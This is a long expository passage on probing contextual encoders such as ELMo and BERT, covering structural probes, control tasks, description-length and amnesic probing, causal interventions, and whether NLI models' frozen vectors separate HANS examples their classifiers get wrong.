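Context helps most with grammar. It adds 19 points to ELMo's score on core roles but only 1 on finer properties, such as whether the pusher is aware of pushing. Yet in the study of 53 encoders, ELMo did no better on the sentence-structure diagnostics than an LSTM with random weights. ELMo's vectors seem to carry a good deal of syntax that the NLI classifier did not turn into correct answers, as the unused-feature explanation predicts.

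Tenney and colleagues added two further baselines to see where ELMo's advantage came from. The first kept ELMo's bottom layer but randomised all the weights above it. The learned weights accounted for more than 70% of the improvement over words alone, and the architecture for up to 30%. The second let the probe see the context-free vectors of nearby words. With one neighbour on each side, it closed 72% of the gap between words alone and full ELMo, and with two, 79%. Most of ELMo's gain therefore comes from local context. But when a word and its grammatical head were eight words apart, ELMo's score fell by only 7 points, while the scores of the neighbour-based probes fell quickly with distance.

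Their probe was a small neural network, so it may have computed some of the answers itself. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues used linear models on frozen vectors from ELMo, BERT and OpenAI's first GPT model across sixteen tasks. These models often rivalled the best systems built for the task, though they failed on some tasks.

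### Parse trees as distances

In edge probing, researchers specify which words the probe looks at, and the probe predicts a label. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested the stricter claim that the vectors contain a sentence's whole parse tree.

In a dependency tree, each word is linked to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. In the usual scheme for such trees, "danced" in the HANS premise "The doctor near the actor danced" is one link from "doctor" but three from "actor" (through "doctor" and "near"), even though "actor" is the word right before "danced". A model whose vectors reflected these distances would have the information it needs to avoid concluding that the actor danced.

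The structural probe is a single matrix B, which projects the vectors into a smaller or equal space. The squared distance between words i and j after projection is

d(i, j)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

Hewitt and Manning trained B to minimize the sum of the absolute differences between these values and the true tree distances over all pairs of words. For each new sentence, they linked the words into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance, then calculated the share of links that matched the human annotation.

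Linking each word to its neighbour got 48.9% of the tree's links right. ELMo's context-free layer got 26.8%, and ELMo with a random layer on top got 59.8%, the best of the baselines. The trained encoders got 77.0% (ELMo), 79.8% (the smaller BERT) and 82.5% (BERT-large). Projecting their 768 or 1,024 dimensions down to 64 or 128 was enough, so the tree occupies a small part of the space. BERT's best results came from middle layers (the 7th of 12 and the 15th of 24), whereas the NLI head reads the CLS vector from the top layer.

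Hewitt and Manning acknowledged that a deep network would almost certainly parse better from the same vectors, but they kept the probe simple to test how the vectors are arranged. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applies their method, with a 64-dimensional projection, to large language models.

A probe's good score may still depend on more than syntax. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested probes on grammatical sentences made of invented words. The probes did worse than on ordinary text and lost much of their lead over the baselines, so part of their success had come from the meanings of words. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that structural probes of generative models are biased towards linking words that are close together, which could lead them to wrongly link "actor" with "danced".

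### Why "contains the information" is too weak

These results can be read as showing that BERT contains information about syntax. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved that this claim is true but uninformative.

They measured information with a standard quantity from information theory. Let T be the property, such as a word's part of speech, and R the encoder's vector. The mutual information between them is

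I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the vector. The data-processing inequality states that no computation on a piece of data can increase what it tells you about something else. BERT's vectors are computed from the sentence S and nothing else, so they can't hold more information about its syntax than the sentence does.

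They hold no less, either, provided that no two sentences ever produce the same vectors. This is a mild assumption, because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. Some function could then, in principle, turn the vectors back into the sentence, and applying the inequality twice gives

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last terms are equal, so all of them are. The same argument applies to ELMo, and to a network with random weights if it gives different sentences different representations. It also applies to a single vector that depends on the whole sentence, such as CLS. Such a vector is large enough to identify a sentence of twenty word pieces, since its 768 32-bit numbers hold 24,576 bits and specifying twenty pieces from BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 takes only about 300.

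The missing-feature explanation is therefore informative only as a claim that the feature is not accessible. As a claim that the encoder lacks the information, it is false for nearly every encoder, including useless ones.

Unlike most researchers, Pimentel and colleagues concluded that anyone who wants to measure information should use the most powerful probe available. Any probe gives only a lower bound on mutual information, because a better one might reduce the remaining uncertainty further. They tested a multilingual BERT this way in eleven languages and compared it with fastText, whose word vectors ignore context. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits per word. The probe on BERT left 0.23 bits and the probe on fastText left 0.39. BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. For grammatical relations it did better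 in all of them, but its largest advantage, in English, was 12% of the initial uncertainty.

In some languages, including Turkish and Finnish, probes recovered less information about parts of speech from BERT than from fastText. In theory, BERT must contain at least as much, because a BERT vector determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. The discrepancy arose because real probes learn from limited data, so even an experiment designed to measure only information partly measured how easy that information was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues urged others to define ease of extraction rigorously and wrote that they knew of hardly any attempt to do so.

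### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already proposed a check on how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. For each linguistic task, they built a control task with the same inputs and the same set of labels, but with the labels assigned at random. In the control for part-of-speech tagging, each word in the vocabulary receives a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. "Doctor" might always be a verb and "the" always a plural noun. A probe can learn this only by memorizing the vocabulary. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

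selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a test set has 1,000 words, 950 of which also occur in the training data, and guessing the most common tag gets 5 of the other 50 right. A probe that memorizes perfectly gets 955 words right on the control task, or 95.5%. If it scores 97.0% on real parts of speech, its selectivity is only 1.5 points, and much of its accuracy may come from memorization. A weaker probe that scores 96.5% on the real task and 70.0% on the control has a selectivity of 26.5 points. Its slightly lower accuracy is better evidence about the encoder, because this probe is poor at memorizing.

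Hewitt and Liang found almost this contrast on ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points of accuracy but had a huge capacity to memorize. On the harder task of finding each word's grammatical head, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on real grammar and 93.0% on the control, which gave each word an arbitrary rule such as "always attach to the last word of the sentence". Dropout, the usual way to limit memorization in such networks, helped little.

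Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that some of the accuracy on the first layer comes from words being easier to identify there.

Edge probing used unselective networks as probes. This weakens the evidence from its absolute scores more than from its comparisons with the lexical baseline, because the baseline used the same probe and had the same opportunity to memorize words.

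Pimentel and colleagues objected that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, and asked why a probe should be penalized for memorizing when learning a language involves so much of it. They also pointed out that control tasks remove ambiguity by giving each word one fixed label, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a more direct problem when its probe, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on the random-tag task. That score would make it the least selective probe tested, although the other experiments had suggested the opposite. Random labels were meant to keep the encoder from helping, but they depend only on word identity, so an encoder helps if its vectors make word identity easy to read. Selectivity remains a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability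 research, still presents it as the remedy for overpowered probes.

### Counting bits instead of right answers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure ease of extraction shortly before Pimentel and colleagues called for one. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the encoder's vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the vectors, a short message is enough.

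If there are K possible labels, Alice needs n·log₂K bits to send n labels without using the vectors. A trained probe reduces this number, because labels that it predicts confidently and correctly take almost no bits. But Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, so the message length has to account for the probe too. Voita and Titov accounted for it in two ways.

The online code sends the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without any prediction. Both of them then train the same probe on what Bob has received, she uses it to compress the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n, the total length is

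L = t₁·log₂K − Σ log₂ p(block i+1 | vectors, probe trained on the first tᵢ examples)

with the sum running from i = 1 to S − 1. For 1,000 labels with four equally common values, sending everything uncompressed costs 2,000 bits. Suppose that with one encoder a probe needs 100 examples before it predicts well, after which each label costs 0.2 bits. The total is 200 + 180 = 380 bits. With another encoder the probe learns nothing useful until it has seen 800 examples, and then does just as well. The total is 1,600 + 40 = 1,640 bits. Final accuracy would be the same for both, but the feature is far more accessible in the first encoder.

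The variational code charges for the probe directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and E averages over weights drawn from β. The KL term measures how far training moved the weights, so a complicated rule takes more bits to encode than a simple one. This method also prunes units the probe doesn't need.

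Accuracy was misleading on ELMo's context-free layer, where the probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on the control task's random tags. The description length, measured with the online code, was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. On the first contextual layer, the figures were 96 and 515 kilobits. After pruning, the probe for real tags on that layer kept 55 and 35 units in its top two layers, and the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. Voita and Titov repeated the test on the context-free layer with ten probe designs. The control task had higher accuracy in eight of them, but never a shorter description length.

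Description length also separates pretrained encoders from random ones more clearly than probe accuracy does. A part-of-speech probe scored 97.8% on ELMo and 95.7% on ELMo with random upper layers, but the online code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. For semantic roles, the accuracies were 91.9% and 84.4%, and the code lengths were 212 and 365 kilobits. Description length can also help predict which of several available features a model will come to rely on.

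### Neighbouring words as a rival explanation

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) showed in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* that a probe may work out grammar by itself even if it sees only one word's vector at a time and so can't compare words. They trained a small probe to name the words next to a given word, from a vocabulary of 8,282, using only that word's vector.

The probe correctly identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time from BERT's best layers. Its accuracy fell to 24.2% for words two positions away and 14.7% for words three away. For either adjacent word, it scored about 44% with ELMo's best layer and about 12% with BERT's context-free layer. The vectors therefore partly record the surrounding text, and a probe could use that information to learn grammar from its training labels.

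Kunz and Kuhlmann called this the context-only hypothesis and argued that no existing baseline rules it out. Control tasks test only memorization, and context-free vectors leave out the neighbouring words. An encoder with random weights does mix in some context, but pretraining may just produce a better compressed copy of that context. Two neighbours on each side recover 79% of ELMo's advantage, as we would expect if the hypothesis were true.

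They also questioned the assumption that limiting a probe's training data shows what is easy to extract. If BERT's middle layers make grammar accessible, their lead over the context-free layer should be largest when examples are scarce. But the context-free layer did better with up to 1,024 training examples when the probe had to name the grammatical relation between two words, and with up to 512 when it had to decide whether one word was the head of the other. Individual words are easier to recognize in the context-free layer, so the probe there quickly learned easy cases, such as the link between "the" and its noun. Training on few examples may therefore favour whatever is easiest to memorize, so a learning curve is safer than a single small sample.

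This objection weakens the claim that BERT represents parse trees more than it weakens the unused-feature explanation. An NLI classifier only needs a representation of the sentence from which it can easily learn who did what to whom, and that need not be a parse tree. If a good copy of the neighbouring words is enough, the feature is still accessible. Such copies help less when the subject and verb are far apart, so the evidence that ELMo performs well over long distances matters more in those cases.

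### Features the training task did not need

When a probe recovers a feature such as tense from a model trained on NLI, researchers have often taken this as a sign that the model relies on the feature to judge entailment. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested that inference in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by making the feature useless for that task.

In one study, researchers kept only the MNLI pairs whose premise and hypothesis both had a past-tense main verb, which left 69,652 training pairs. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help tell the labels apart. They trained sentence encoders on these pairs and on an equally large random sample of MNLI, froze both, and probed them for tense on new sentences. With an LSTM encoder that averaged its word vectors, the probe scored 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. They found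 the same for whether the subject or the object was singular or plural.

Most of the tense information came from the encoders' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same kind of encoder on ordinary MNLI starting from random word vectors, the tense score fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The probe still beat guessing, and its score was about the same when they made tense useless for the task.

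The researchers had full control over an artificial task in which the premise and hypothesis were strings of letters. The premise entailed the hypothesis if both began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. Although c had nothing to do with the answer, a probe on the trained encoder detected it far above chance. Smaller encoders kept less information about c, while a larger probe did not reliably extract more.

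The experiments used simple encoders that predate BERT, with GloVe word vectors, so the figures don't carry over to pretrained encoders, but the reasoning does. Merchant and colleagues found that BERT keeps its linguistic features through fine-tuning on MNLI, but this doesn't show that the fine-tuned model uses them. Ravichander and colleagues considered a negative probing result more informative than a positive one, since a model can hardly rely on a feature that no probe can find.

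### Removing a feature

To find out whether a model uses a feature, one has to change the feature and see whether the answer changes. Yanai Elazar, Shauli Ravfogel, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2021) by erasing it. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and then removed from every vector the part that the probe relied on. If the probe reads the property along a direction w, the new vector is

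h′ = h − (w·h / w·w)·w

A new probe might still find the property along another direction, so they kept training probes and removing their directions until no linear probe did better than guessing. They then passed the edited vectors on and checked how well BERT could still predict words. Deleting many directions does damage regardless of what those directions encode, so they compared the result with deleting the same number of random directions.

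How easily a probe recovered a property did not predict how much BERT depended on it. For example, a probe could find phrase boundaries quite well, but erasing this information hardly affected BERT's predictions, whereas erasing information about parts of speech made them much worse. Erasure removes only what a linear probe can find, so nonlinear traces of a property may remain, and it may also remove other properties that lie along the same directions.

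The experiment tested word prediction, the pretraining task, so it isn't direct evidence about NLI. But it can distinguish whether a single model holds a feature from whether it uses that feature, which ordinary probing can't do.

### Redundant copies and false negatives

When an edit like this has no effect, it may have failed to change the information the model uses. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) gave a simple example in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* Suppose a vector holds two identical copies of a sentence's syntax, and the probe learns to read one while the model's later layers read the other. Editing the probe's copy leaves the answer unchanged, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the model ignores syntax.

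They found signs of such redundancy in BERT. They split each 768-number vector from the fourth layer in half and estimated how much each half revealed about a word's depth in the parse tree. For BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, the halves held about 2.3 and 2.7 units of information and the whole vector only 2.8, so the two halves carry mostly the same information about depth.

To fix this, they hid a random part of the vector from the probe at each training step, so that it couldn't depend on a single copy of the information. They call the result a dropout probe. To edit a vector, they adjusted it step by step until the probe gave a different parse, then passed it through the rest of the model. In "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", the blank should be "were" if the girl and the dog are both tall, and "was" if the man saw the girl and only the dog was tall. Pushing the vectors towards either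 parse shifted BERT's choice towards the matching verb. For one type of probe, the edits had little effect without dropout and a much larger effect with it.

An earlier study found no sign that a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions used syntax, but Tucker and colleagues used dropout probes and found signs that it did. They also improved the model's answers to difficult questions, such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", by moving its vectors towards the correct parse.

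On NLI, they found that editing a model's syntax had no effect. They fine-tuned one BERT on MNLI alone and another on MNLI plus HANS, and tested both on pairs such as "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" and "The keys are green". Both models always answered entailment, and no edit shifted their predicted probabilities by more than 1 percentage point. On 486 HANS-style pairs, including "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced", the MNLI model scored 50% because it always answered entailment. Giving it the correct parse did not help. The model trained on HANS scored 99%, and editing its syntax made no difference either.

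The MNLI result matches what the unused-feature explanation predicts, since the model kept giving the shared-words answer even after edits pushed the right parse into its vectors. The HANS result suggests that 99% accuracy can come from recognizing templates. But both are null results, and dropout probes reduce the risk of a false negative without removing it. Tucker and colleagues also trained the probes on single sentences and edited only one sentence of each pair that the NLI models read. The same edits did affect the question-answering model, which also reads two texts at once, so these choices probably don't fully explain the null results.

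### Swapping a feature between examples

Erasing or rewriting a feature depends on a probe to locate it. Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts avoided using a probe in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020) by copying vectors from one example into another. They built a dataset of NLI pairs in which the two sentences differ by one word, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. Some pairs contain a negation, like the "downward monotone" examples of the GLUE set.

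A simple algorithm solves these pairs by working out which of the two words is more general, storing the answer, and reversing it if there is a negation. Geiger and his co-authors asked whether BERT stores such an intermediate answer. For example, pair A is "She has a tulip" and "She has a flower", which is entailment. Pair B is "She doesn't have a vehicle" and "She doesn't have a truck", which is also entailment because of the negation. The researcher runs BERT on both pairs, copies one internal vector from the run on A into the same place in the run on B, and computes the rest of the run on B. If that vector stores the relation between the words, BERT should now combine "the second word is more general" with a negation, and its answer for B should change to neutral. If the vector stores something else, many such swaps should produce a different pattern of answers.

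Models trained on standard NLI data failed systematically on the pairs with negation, and further training on the new dataset fixed this. In the BERT model that had this further training, the swaps changed the answers as the algorithm predicts, but only within certain subsets of the examples. So a BERT-based classifier can use the relation between words together with negation, at least some of the time, after training on data where doing so helps. The interventions don't show whether a model trained only on MNLI has the same intermediate answer but doesn't use it.

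### What an intervention can establish

Marc Canby, Adam Davies and colleagues later tested the interventions themselves in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2025), measuring how completely each method changes the target property and how little it disturbs other properties. They found a trade-off between the two in every method they compared. Interventions that were more reliable by both standards had larger effects on the models' behaviour, and nonlinear interventions were almost always more reliable than linear ones. A weak effect may therefore reflect an incomplete edit, as with redundant copies, and a strong effect may come from disturbing other properties.

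*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), by Denis Sutter and colleagues, identifies a deeper problem with swapping experiments, which need a map from parts of the network to the variables of an algorithm. Geiger's original version used a whole vector as the variable, and later versions learn the map, which is usually linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. In their experiments, language models with random weights passed the swapping test perfectly on a task they could not perform.

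Just as a sufficiently powerful probe can find any feature in any encoder, a sufficiently powerful map can make any network appear to use any algorithm. A positive result is therefore informative only if the researcher limits the probe or map. However, a test limited to linear maps can miss a variable that the network uses but stores in a nonlinear form.

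## Retraining the classifier while the encoder stays fixed

Probes for subjects, objects and parse trees test for information that inference relies on. A more direct test is to freeze the encoder of a fine-tuned NLI model and train a new classifier, the part that turns the encoder's vectors into an answer, on the inference labels. If the new classifier succeeds on HANS where the old one failed, the vectors contained information that the old one didn't use. It is harder to establish what that information is.

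### Three refits of increasing strength

The smallest possible change is to move only the decision threshold. An MNLI classifier gives each pair three scores and answers with the label that scores highest. A pair's margin is its entailment score minus the larger of the other two, so the classifier answers "entailment" whenever the margin is above 0.

Suppose that on HANS the margins of the entailment pairs average 6 and those of the non-entailment pairs average 3, both with a standard deviation of 0.75. A threshold of zero lies four standard deviations below the lower average, so the model answers "entailment" almost every time and gets about 50% right. A threshold of 4.5 lies two standard deviations from each average, so it classifies about 98% of the pairs correctly without any change to the encoder or the classifier's weights. On MNLI, however, the new threshold would misclassify every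 true entailment with a margin between 0 and 4.5.

Moving the threshold works only if the margins already rank the pairs in roughly the right order. When they don't, a new linear classifier on the same frozen vectors may still succeed. Suppose the vector recorded just two things: a, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise, and b, which is +1 if the two sentences agree on who did what to whom and −1 if they don't. Let the head compute

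margin = 8a − 3.5 + 1.5b

Every HANS pair has a = 1, so the margins are 6 and 3, as above, and a new threshold is enough to separate the two labels. If the head's weight on b were zero, every HANS pair would have a margin of 4.5 and no threshold could separate them. A refitted classifier could put weight on b and separate them perfectly. With BERT's 768-number vectors, refitting the classifier for two labels adjusts 769 values, while changing the threshold adjusts one.

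Retraining the whole model, including the encoder, is the most powerful refit and the hardest to interpret. With 110 million weights free to change, the model may learn a feature it lacked before, so success doesn't show that the encoder already had the feature.

Delbari and Pilehvar cite a 2021 study in which Yadollah Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues significantly changed BERT's accuracy on HANS just by adjusting the threshold. Delbari and Pilehvar used the linear refit in their own experiments.

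### Separating the classes in the CLS vector

Delbari and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT, the smaller DistilBERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with longer pretraining on more text, on MNLI. They then froze each model and fitted a linear classifier to its CLS vectors, using the labels of whichever test set they were studying. They call the resulting accuracy linear separability. As a control, they shuffled the labels and fitted again. The results for BERT were:

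| Test set | MNLI classifier | Linear refit | Refit to shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 | 82.4 | 48.0 |
| HANS | 65.0 | 95.6 | 56.2 |
| Numerical stress test | 42.6 | 97.4 | 51.5 |
| "And true is true" added | 59.0 | 80.9 | 48.0 |
| "And false is not true" added | 56.0 | 80.1 | 47.9 |

The 65.0% accuracy on HANS combines 97.7% on the pairs where the shared-words rules are right and 32.4% on the pairs where they are wrong. The refit's 95.6% covers different examples from the 32.4%, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the refit's improvement.

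We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how much a new threshold could recover. BERT answered "entailment" for 97.7% of the entailment pairs and 67.6% of the others. If the margins in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, their averages are about 1.5 standard deviations apart, and the best threshold would get about 78% right. Margins on HANS probably cluster by template, so the true figure may be quite different. But this estimate suggests that more than half of the improvement from 65.0% to 95.6% comes from new weights rather than a new threshold.

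The head's accuracy on the misleading HANS pairs ranged from 9.6% for DistilBERT to 50.1% for RoBERTa, while separability on HANS stayed between 91.1% and 95.6%. Fine-tuning on SNLI instead of MNLI gave similar results. Delbari and Pilehvar also plotted the vectors in three dimensions, which kept about 77% of the variance. The MNLI pairs formed three petals, one per label. Most of the HANS pairs lay beneath the entailment petal, where the two HANS classes occupied different regions. The head, trained only on MNLI pairs, labelled nearly all of these HANS pairs as entailment.

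The shuffled-label scores are oddly high. They exceed chance, which is 50% for HANS and 33% for the numerical test, but a classifier fitted to random labels can't beat chance on average on new examples. Delbari and Pilehvar attribute the high scores to small datasets in a high-dimensional space, which explains them only if the control was fitted and scored on the same examples. A linear classifier with 768 weights, fitted to 30,000 random two-way labels, gets about 56% of those labels right, almost exactly what they report. If they scored the real labels in the same way, the refit scores include some memorization of individual pairs. This can't account for much of the 95.6% on HANS, which has 30,000 pairs, but the effect could be somewhat larger on the numerical test, which has 7,596.

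The last two rows of the table are the least striking but perhaps the most convincing. Their pairs come from the ordinary MNLI development set, with an irrelevant phrase added. The phrase lowered the original classifier's accuracy by 25 points or more, but refitting the classifier brought accuracy back to within about 2 points of its level on unaltered MNLI. So the phrase moved the vectors across the old classifier's boundaries without destroying the information that distinguishes the three labels.

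### Seeds, balanced overlap and paraphrases

Three further experiments test whether the encoder or the classifier is at fault. In the first, Delbari and Pilehvar compared two copies of BERT fine-tuned with different random seeds. One scored 67.6% on HANS and the other 52.8%, but their separability was nearly the same, at 95.5% and 95.0%. The researchers conclude that the encoder reliably acquires the relevant knowledge and that the classifier, whose weights start out random, is the unstable part.

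Equal separability shows that the weaker run's encoder kept the information the refitted classifier uses. It doesn't show that the instability comes from the classifier alone, because fine-tuning adjusts the encoder and classifier together, and two encoders can separate the same classes equally well along different directions. Two runs are also a small sample, given how widely HANS scores vary between seeds.

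The second experiment removed the shared-words shortcut from the training data. Delbari and Pilehvar sorted the MNLI training pairs into 100 bins by the percentage of words the two sentences share. In each bin they kept equal numbers of all three labels, which left about 235,000 of 392,000 pairs. BERT trained on this balanced set did better on the misleading HANS pairs (48.8%, up from 32.4%) but worse on the others (79.1%, down from 97.7%), so its overall score fell from 65.0% to 63.9%. Delbari and Pilehvar argue that balancing should have raised the overall score if reliance on overlap were the main cause of the failure.

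The results fit another explanation at least as well, namely that overlap caused the bias and MNLI also contained little information about sentence roles. When trained on all of MNLI, BERT answered "entailment" 30 percentage points more often for entailment pairs than for non-entailment pairs. After balancing, the difference was 28 points. Balancing therefore made BERT less likely to answer "entailment" in general but no better at telling the pairs apart, much as a higher threshold would. Half of the few MNLI pairs that break the overlap rule involve a dropped negation, and discarding pairs can't add examples in which subject and object are swapped.

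In the third experiment, separability was low. Delbari and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases on QQP, a standard set of question pairs, and tested it on PAWS, which was built by scrambling the words of existing sentences, so its pairs share most of their words. BERT labelled most PAWS pairs as paraphrases, although nearly half are not. Refitting a linear classifier on the frozen encoder reached only 61.4% accuracy, compared with 57.2% when the labels were shuffled.

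This result makes the HANS score more meaningful, since it shows that a linear refit doesn't succeed on every dataset. But the refit may have succeeded on HANS because its sentences come from templates. PAWS also tests whether a model notices word order when the words are the same, and the refit failed on its varied sentences. The training tasks differ as well, so the comparison can't settle this.

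### A study that found less

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) ran a similar test in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning* and got much lower scores on HANS. They fine-tuned BERT-large on between 25 and 16,000 MNLI pairs, using only entailments and contradictions. They then turned each test pair into two statements, one answering "yes" to whether the hypothesis follows and one answering "no". The probes used the CLS vectors of these statements from layer 23 of 24 to predict which answer was right.

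Their supervised probe was logistic regression, fitted to labelled examples. The unsupervised probe, Contrast Consistent Search, comes from Collin Burns and colleagues and uses no labels. It gives the "yes" statement a probability p⁺ of being true and the "no" statement a probability p⁻, and training minimizes

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the probabilities sum to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when either probability is close to zero, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. If the vectors contain a strong direction for truth, this search may find it without labeled answers.

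| Fine-tuning pairs | Supervised, MNLI | Supervised, HANS | Unsupervised, MNLI | Unsupervised, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.61 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | about 0.5 |
| 8,000 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.70 | about 0.5 |
| 16,000 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | about 0.5 |
| 8,000 MNLI and 8,000 HANS | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux treat the gap between a probe's scores on MNLI and HANS as a measure of how much the model relies on shortcuts. They find no gap before fine-tuning, so they conclude that the shortcuts emerge during it, once the model has seen more than about 1,000 pairs. But a shortcut that fails on HANS doesn't help a probe fitted to HANS labels. The probe's score measures how accessible the right answer is in the vectors, not whether the model uses it. The drop to 0.58 at 8,000 pairs is also hard to reconcile with steadily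 growing reliance on shortcuts. They saw the drop in repeated experiments, though less of it in layer 24, and could not fully explain it.

Both studies found that the encoder's vectors contain more information than the model's answers reflect. The model tuned on 16,000 pairs scored at chance on HANS, while the supervised probe scored 0.72. The studies differ on how much extra information the vectors contain, and several differences in design may explain why.

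One difference is the amount of fine-tuning. Delbari and Pilehvar used all 392,000 MNLI training pairs, and separability on HANS rose as they increased the share from 5% to 100%. Even their smallest share, about 19,600 pairs, exceeds the largest MNLI sample in the other study. Another difference is the absence of neutral pairs in the other study. Many of the misleading HANS pairs are neutral in ordinary NLI terms, since "The doctor near the actor danced" leaves open whether the actor danced. A model fine-tuned only on entailments and contradictions has not been trained to separate entailment from neutral.

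The probes also used different inputs and amounts of data. Their inputs were yes-or-no statements rather than the premise and hypothesis pairs of ordinary NLI fine-tuning, and the vector had to reflect whether a stated answer was right, not just how two sentences relate. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux split 2,000 examples between training and testing in each run of the supervised probe, and each vector had 1,024 numbers. A linear probe with about as many weights as training examples can fit those examples perfectly and still predict new ones badly.

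Too few examples can't be the whole explanation, because the same probe reached 0.86 on MNLI. But fine-tuning makes the MNLI distinction the most prominent one in the CLS vector, so a few hundred labels may be enough to find it, while a weaker direction that matters only for HANS may take thousands. Both studies would then be right, since the fine-tuned vectors would contain the HANS distinction but it would be hard to find with few labels. Model size is a less likely cause, since Delbari and Pilehvar found that separability was also high in the larger BERT. Nobody has changed these design choices one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

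The unsupervised scores deserve less weight. Many properties besides truth flip between a "yes" statement and a "no" statement, and any of them can satisfy the formula. For the model trained partly on HANS, the supervised probe scored 0.83 on HANS and the unsupervised one only 0.62, so an unsupervised score near chance is weak evidence that a model's vectors lack the answer.

### Recognizing templates instead of inferring

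A refitted classifier scores higher on HANS (95.6%) than on MNLI (82.4%). Delbari and Pilehvar take this as a sign that the encoder contains the knowledge HANS requires. But since each of the 30 HANS subcases has a single label, the classifier may only be recognizing templates.

In 768 dimensions, a linear classifier can divide 30 points in any way, unless the points happen to lie in a special arrangement. If the CLS vectors of each of the 30 subcases form a tight cluster, a retrained classifier could fit labels assigned to the subcases at random about as well as it fits the real ones.

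The shuffled-label control doesn't detect this, because shuffling the labels pair by pair breaks the link between template and label. A better control, similar to Hewitt and Liang's random tags, would label all pairs from 15 randomly chosen subcases as entailment and all pairs from the other 15 as non-entailment, then refit the classifier. Only one of the roughly 155 million possible choices matches the real labels. If the refit also scored around 95% on random choices, its 95.6% on the real labels would not be evidence of inference.

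Another check is to fit the classifier on, say, 20 subcases and test it on the remaining 10. Its performance should carry over to the new sentence types if its decision boundary reflects entailment rather than stored templates. Neither of the 2025 studies reports such a test.

The closest experiment, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, retrained all of BERT instead of fitting a classifier to frozen vectors. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added most of the HANS subcases to the MNLI training data and withheld the others. BERT did well on withheld sentences that begin with an adverb such as "certainly" or "probably", whichever label was correct. It scored 0% on withheld passives that are entailments. The training data contained passives that were not entailments, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. A classifier refit on frozen vectors could easily learn the same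 kind of rule, and this would look like success if the test withheld no subcases.

The numerical stress test has regularities of its own, as Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, discovered. Its 7,596 pairs are divided equally among the three labels, and three rules that involve no arithmetic get 82% of them right:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer contradiction. This is right for all 1,235 such pairs.
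2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer neutral. This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
3. Otherwise the phrase is in the premise, so answer entailment. This is right for 2,466 of 3,697 pairs.

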